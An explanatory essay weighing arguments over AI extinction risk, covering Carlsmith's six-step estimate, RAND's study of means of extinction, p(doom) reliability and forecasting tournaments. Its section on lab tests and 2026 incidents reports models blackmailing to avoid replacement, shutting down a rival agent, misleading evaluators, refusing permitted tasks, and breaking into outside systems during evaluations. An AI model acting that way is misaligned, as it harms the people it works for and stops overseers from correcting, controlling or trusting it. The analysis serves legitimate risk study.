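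The evidence favors further rapid growth over the next year on tasks that a computer can check. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over that period, although its view changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in its conclusion. Measurements of progress on work that needs judgement are too few and too recent to estimate a growth rate. Forecasts for several years out depend mostly on whether AI's contribution to its own research keeps growing, and one disputed year at one company is not enough to determine that.

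## Getting from capable AI to human extinction

Extending METR's trend line can forecast how capable AI will become, but not whether it will kill anyone. To argue that capable AI would lead to extinction, risk advocates need a causal account with at least four parts. An AI must have aims that conflict with human survival, seek the power to pursue them, defeat the safeguards and the people who try to stop it, and have a physical means of killing everyone, including people on remote islands. Any of these could fail to happen even as AI becomes more capable.

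In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, whose guests include many leading researchers. The guests left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with under a tenth of their factual ones. Yet much of their disagreement is about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. They agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what today's systems can do, but disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep pace, as they have after earlier breakthroughs, but Yampolskiy answers that people would have no second attempt after extinction.

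### Aims, power and safeguards

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that adopt goals against human interests. The second route usually assumes an AI at or above human level.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked out the second route in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost anything. An AI that is trying to cure a disease, for example,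 cannot do so after someone switches it off. Researchers call these intermediate aims instrumental goals. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up.

Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explains how an AI's objective can go wrong. Engineers design how a model learns rather than what it does, and what it learns is too complex for them to inspect fully. Suppose they give it a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within the rule, there is no problem. If the two conflict, a capable system will look for a reading of the rule that satisfies its letter, as a company's lawyers do with the law. Bengio's simplest explanation is that somebody who would welcome rule by machines could give an AI the goal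 of preserving itself.

A system with an incentive to seek power will do so only if its goals extend far enough into the future for power to be useful, and if training has failed to remove the tendency. Carlsmith thinks that strong selection against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. A system that only pretended to be safe would have to care about being released, benefit from its release, and deceive developers who were watching for pretence.

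He expects safeguards to fail for largely social reasons. Developers who accept slower or weaker systems for safety fall behind those who don't, and some developers are much less cautious than others. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until resistance was worth the risk.

### The physical means of killing everyone

Even if an AI defeated every human safeguard, eight billion people would still be alive. Critics have long complained that the warnings are vague about how those people would die. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, asked supporters of the one-sentence statement of 2023 to explain how extinction could happen. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, objects that scenarios about AI-made pathogens lack workable detail.

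Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by working out in detail how AI might cause extinction. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone. Vermeer described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in May 2025.

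Nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team considered pandemics a plausible threat, though one that would be hard to carry out to the point of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them another way. Ordinary climate change would leave places near the poles habitable, but industrial production of far stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

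The team concluded that an AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer calls this immensely challenging but not absurd, and the findings did not fully support his original hypothesis. He still opposes halting AI development because people would forgo its benefits.

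Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the killing is easy once an AI has control. Past genocides needed little technology, and an AI that had permanently won would have no reason to hurry. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, which is hardest for an attacker with little time. But the argument then depends more on the earlier steps, since the AI must already have won for good and must still have a reason to kill everyone. Bengio suggests self-protection as a motive, since an AI with robots to do its physical work could remove the people who might turn it off. That motive weakens as the AI's control grows, because people who cannot turn it off are no threat. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an AI would want to use the whole Earth for resources. This motive does not weaken as control grows, but it requires an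 AI with very large ambitions and no concern for people.

### What 81 academic papers assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academic papers handle these steps. Their review, *AI going rogue?*, appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language publications on existential risk and AI. They found 233, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of those 81.

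The reviewers found that a considerable proportion of the papers tied the loss of human control to consciousness, sentience, self-awareness or similar traits. These papers tended to assume that a machine would have such traits rather than explain how it would acquire them. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers also found that almost no paper discussed the chips, data, investment, institutions or politics on which AI depends. Most treated AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply grow. Thorstad, who discussed physical and economic bottlenecks, was among the few exceptions.

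The finding about minds damages the papers that assume AI has a mind, but the causal account does not require one. Carlsmith's systems need plans and objectives. Bengio says that consciousness may not matter, since the danger depends on a system's capabilities and goals. The argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not require even an intention to harm people. In its analysis, misaligned AI can combine with human misuse, organisational failures, and competition to deploy systems.

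Leaving out the material conditions is a greater problem for the advocates. Even Carlsmith takes his forecast of when the relevant systems will arrive from outside his report and does not defend it there. The complaint about social conditions applies less to him, because he discusses commercial incentives, regulation, competition and the chance that early accidents prompt a response.

Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases leave out some of the field's views. The gap is large, because risk advocates have made much of their case in books and online reports, including Carlsmith's. The search terms included "rogue AI", which favours dramatic papers. The review also uses words such as "many" and "considerable" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether 20 papers assume a conscious machine or 60. Faults in the reviewed papers cannot establish the reviewers' conclusion that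 these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise, and the reviewers themselves write that the futures can be neither proved nor disproved.

### Chimpanzees and chess players

Risk advocates answer the demand for detail by saying that their argument applies to any agent far more capable than people and does not project the behaviour of present systems. They often draw an analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate humans control because of intelligence rather than strength, and conclude that chimpanzees would have been wise to think twice before creating humans.

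Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human power may owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to individual intelligence. Most importantly, chimpanzees did not influence how humans evolved, while people can shape many aspects of how they build and use AI. Chimpanzees also still exist, so their position is a reasonable picture of disempowerment but not of extinction. To argue for extinction, an advocate has to point to the species that humans did wipe out, often unintentionally, and explain why people would end up like them rather than like chimpanzees.

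Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves Stockfish will make. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does. So a critic cannot refute a prediction of defeat merely by pointing out that nobody has described the winning plan.

That much is right, and it answers the simplest demands for a detailed account of how extinction would happen. But the chess prediction is confident because it rests on a vast record of games between strong and weak players, under fixed rules and with equal pieces. No such record exists for humans against superintelligence. A weaker player can also win with a big enough advantage at the start, and people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the off switches. An AI would have to gain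 control of these through time-consuming work in the physical world. The analogy also assumes an opponent that is trying to win, and critics dispute whether an AI would be trying to.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 instead of relying on analogies. He gives each claim a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Claim, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
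|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
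| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he did not give a new number for each step. He asks readers to treat all these figures as tentative. When he used low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

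Even if rapid progress made the first two claims in the table certain, the product would rise only to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10 per cent. Further gains in capability would raise it only if they also raised one of the other four probabilities. They might well do so. Carlsmith thinks that very rapid progress would leave less time to learn from early failures. But an advocate has to argue for such an effect separately, because a graph of time horizons does not show it.

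The chain also ends in permanent disempowerment rather than extinction, so estimating the risk of extinction means multiplying by the chance that the systems in charge then kill everyone. He gives no figure for that chance, but if it were one half, his original 5 per cent would become 2.5 per cent.

Multiplying long chains has a bad reputation among risk advocates, and Yudkowsky calls the error it invites the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is a failure to take the earlier steps seriously. For two claims A and B,

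p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

and the second factor may be much larger than the chance of B on its own. A world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power is a world in which many defences have failed, so further failures are more likely there than they look from here. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 50 per cent, while someone who treats them as unrelated gets 25.

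People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of 35 per cent, and ten at 80 per cent give 11 per cent, so a critic can make almost any risk look small by dividing the argument for it into more steps. Carlsmith checked his own result with a three-step version and again got about 5 per cent. He also points out that an argument with only one or two steps can hide conditions it depends on, and that some events do require many things to go wrong.

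The last difficulty is that the product leaves out other ways catastrophe could happen. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and human misuse would add more. If three independent routes to catastrophe had probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 10 per cent.

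Vivid scenarios cause the opposite error. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had been outspoken and concerned with social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters make it too. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations that year, and another for the chance of a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's figure was about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine, even though a suspension could also have happened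 without an invasion.

Each detail added to a month-by-month story of how AI kills everyone makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. An argument can have the same effect if its conclusion needs every premise, because each extra premise makes the conclusion sound better supported while lowering its probability. On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, pessimists gave an average of 5.85 premises per conclusion, slightly more than the optimists' 5.47. Carlsmith's own case struck him as a very specific way for things to go, and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong.

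Advocates who decline the critics' request for workable detail seem evasive, but any specific scenario they offer is improbable. Vermeer takes several broad means of extinction and asks what would block each, which avoids both problems better than telling a single story.

### Whether evidence could count against the warning

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the extinction warning unscientific in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also objects that the claim is unfalsifiable.

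Nobody will run an experiment to test whether capable AI leads to human extinction, and if it did, nobody would be left to record the result. A forecast with a date is a little easier to test. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. Survival until then would be strong evidence against a forecast that extinction was nearly certain, but only weak evidence against an estimate of 5 per cent. The claim that AI will never cause extinction is no easier to test in advance.

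Bengio accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future comparable to a climate model, but replies that governments still have to act under uncertainty and can weigh informed judgement and non-numerical arguments. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward or punishment should decide what one does however improbable it is. He says the probability of extinction from AI is not tiny, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5 per cent. This is a fair answer only if the researchers' guesses are informative, so he is again appealing to authority. He also wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That is a sensible rule for dealing with irreversible harm, but a lack of proof that AI is safe does not show how dangerous it is.

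The objection is more damaging when advocates treat every result as confirmation. If they take bad behavior as evidence of misalignment and good behavior as evidence that the model is hiding its aims, no test can reduce the worry. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to conceal a known bad aim and checking whether other researchers, who have not been told the aim, can find it. The better their methods do on this test, the more reassuring it is when those methods find no bad aim in an ordinary model.

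People can detect errors in individual steps of the causal account, and Sienicki and Sienicki call for research on intermediate quantities that can be measured. Such research has begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start operating outside the companies' control.

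### Laboratory tests and the 2026 incidents

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined the evidence for claims similar to Carlsmith's. It found good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The review concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

Since then, companies' laboratory tests have produced behaviour that looks much more like the feared kind. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The testers had deliberately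 left it few options other than blackmail or accepting replacement. In a later test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The model also misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and on other occasions it refused permitted tasks because it judged them harmful.

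These tests show that instrumental behaviour can emerge from ordinary training without anyone asking for it, which was still mostly a theoretical claim when Carlsmith wrote. They are poor evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in normal use, because the testers built the situations to provoke it. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so the results may understate the problem if a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, or overstate it if the model plays a villain because the scenario is plainly a story.

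The 2026 incidents are valuable because the models entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases. The company then scanned about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

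How much the models were to blame was disputed. Anthropic first wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism appears in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

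Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the similar break-in at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, although they communicated covertly, broke instructions and covered up cheating. It adds that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. The causal account requires lasting aims rather than volition, and none of these incidents shows such aims. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were carrying out an assignment to break into systems but targeted the wrong ones. These cases are relevant to the third part of the account, the defeat of safeguards, because they show that a capable model pursuing a task may cross a boundary its makers thought secure. The damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and the models neither kept what they had gained nor resisted removal.

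Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in a model "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The reassurance therefore depends mainly on the absence of such misalignment. The report lists several ways the company could be wrong about that, including hidden abilities and models that recognise tests more often than it believes.

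METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

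If METR is right about why the risk was low, the reassurance will not last as models improve. Capability trends are therefore relevant to the argument, because they can show how soon an AI's inability to kill people will stop being a safeguard, although they cannot show that it would try. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

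## Putting a probability on extinction

Carlsmith showed the six judgements behind his estimate of 5 per cent, but most people who put a figure on the danger from AI give only the result. Such a figure is often called p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is based on the person's confidence, not on a measurement. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball at random from a bag of ten balls.

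### What the number leaves out

Two people can give the same figure and mean different things by it, because they may have different outcomes, dates or conditions in mind. Hubinger's 10 per cent was for the death of all humans within a decade. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50 per cent on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. If he thought there was an even chance of somebody building it, his overall figure for this route would be 25 per cent. In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Hinton said his own reasoning led him to more than 50 per cent, but he lowered this to between 10 and 20 per cent to allow for other people's views.

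In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to do this with AI because most of the probabilities they meet, such as an insurer's, come from some method, so they assume that any probability does. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, but Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times smaller before using that word.

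The size of the probability matters if anyone calculates with it. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance to 800,000. Both probabilities sound small, but they would justify very different sacrifices.

### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, and trust in the forecaster's judgement. They argue that none works for extinction from AI.

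An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often a future event will happen. Choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made the study of forecasting accuracy famous, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to several broader classes, including failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements.

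For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps anyone judge whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, the main things in doubt. The estimate also depends largely on which class a forecaster chooses. New technologies have caused no human extinctions so far, so a forecaster who starts from them will find extinction from AI almost unthinkable. A great many large mammal species died out after humans arrived, so a forecaster who starts from those will find it quite likely. More data about either class cannot settle which one to use.

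Even a large set of past cases may be too limited to support an estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But the death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten, and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve, too small to notice in the data, would reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. The steepness of the curve also changed considerably during the period studied. There are far fewer data points for deaths from AI, and they would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people worry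 about.

A theory can sometimes fill the gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises, so they can extend the relationship to larger ones. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. This extrapolates well beyond the observed range, but it is reasonable because the same physical laws govern small and large asteroids.

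No comparable laws connect an AI's abilities to what it does with them, or to how governments respond. The nearest attempts estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. They assume it needs about as much as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Both assumptions are shaky, and neither helps estimate the chance that people lose control of AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings dressed up as numbers. A forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a theory to draw on, even if she doesn't have to explain them. Admitting ignorance doesn't produce a sensible number either. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance that Yellowstone has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to rule one out with 99 per cent confidence, so he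 says 5 per cent. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI's progress on well-defined tests, because such events happen often enough to show who forecasts them well. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the later steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, after the ones about what developers will be able to build.

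### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to get reliable probabilities from personal judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Participants made their own forecasts and then argued in teams, and the organisers offered money for accurate predictions and for persuading others. Because nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

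Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the tournament's definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups came closest on nuclear war and were furthest apart on AI, for which Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures:

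| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the spread within each group is larger. Among the experts, the upper-quartile estimate was 48 times the lower-quartile one, so the median of 3 per cent is a poor summary of their answers.

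Hardly anybody changed their mind, even among the most active participants. Several participants later blamed the format. They had argued in slow comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and one waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. Four months of argument should have moved people who were patiently weighing faint clues. The participants most worried about AI fit this pattern, since their forecasts were extreme for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

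The samples were also skewed. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. A tournament about extinction probably appeals most to experts who already think it's a real possibility. That could explain part of the gap between the medians, though nobody knows how much.

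A side experiment suggests that estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers come to mind first. People asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while people asked for odds think of lotteries and lightning. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters,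 who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect is so large that even a small fraction of it could make the difference between a worrying estimate and a negligible one.

### Sceptics and worried experts, face to face

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, with fewer people and more discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the eight-week project, which brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned group. Participants estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, not only extinction. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and many of those who changed their estimates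 gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding do not explain the result. Both groups expected powerful AI, with the sceptics giving a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

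That difference comes from the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the species that died out when a cleverer one arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One reader of the results suggested, sensibly, that this is because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past.

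The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would sway them, though theory had not, and the concerned group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, so most of the disagreement concerns things that no one expects to observe by 2030.

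The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low human wellbeing. People who give a low figure for this century can therefore still be considerably worried about AI. However, these forecasts cover far more than extinction, so they do not show that the sceptics agree with the warning.

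### Which forecasters have been right so far

Of the tournament's 172 short-range questions, 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups had expected green hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

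The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. This result gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insisted on using the tournament's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters'. They had based that advice on earlier research that found trained forecasters better than experts in a field.

The experts were less wrong about mathematics, but that does not show they were right about extinction. The institute compared each person's accuracy so far with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, meaning that people who forecast the near future well were about as worried as those who forecast it badly.

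Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which favours simple rules. Still, a mechanical extrapolation did at least as well as the experts, which counts against critics who dismiss extrapolation in favour of expert judgement.

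### Can a track record expose an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecaster's p(doom) might be far too high, because no realistic track record would reveal a habit of giving 1 per cent to events whose real chance is one in a million. They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G.

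One common measure is the Brier score, (r − x)², where r is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. When the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term is bad luck that no forecaster can avoid. The other is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. F never pays it. G pays (a − p)² whenever p is below the floor a, which here is 0.01. Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is

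∫₀ᵃ (a − p)² dp = a³/3

or about one three-millionth of a point per forecast. Whether anyone can see such a small gap depends on how much luck obscures it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events. Each then has separate luck, and a single Brier score has a variance of about 0.039. The difference between their two averages over n events each has a variance of about 0.078/n. For F to be ahead with 95 per cent probability, the gap must be z = 1.645 standard deviations:

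a³/3 = z × √(0.078/n), so n ≈ 0.7z²/a⁶

With a = 0.01, this comes to about 1.9 trillion forecasts, consistent with their figure on the order of a trillion. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

But nobody who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them different questions. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever p is at least 1 per cent, and the luck cancels out. They differ only on the rarest hundredth of events. There, F gains a tiny amount, a² − p², each time nothing happens, and G gains roughly 2(a − p) on the rare occasions when something does. The variance of the difference per event is then approximately

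∫₀ᵃ 4p(a − p)² dp = a⁴/3

and the condition becomes

a³/3 = z × √(a⁴/3n), so n ≈ 3z²/a²

which is about 81,000. That is more than twenty million times fewer than before. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives a similar result: on the same events it needs about 110,000 forecasts, where Narayanan and Kapoor's set-up needs something of the order of a hundred million.

Most of those 81,000 questions don't help to test G, because only about 810 have a true probability below 1 per cent. A tester could use just those, which are the ones G answers with exactly 1 per cent. If G were right, about eight of the 810 events would happen on average, but the true average is about four. With so few events the 95 per cent is only approximate, but a determined research group could run the test. A forecaster who gave 1 per cent to one-in-a-million events would be even easier to catch. If none of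 300 such independent events happened, 1 per cent would already look doubtful, because the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

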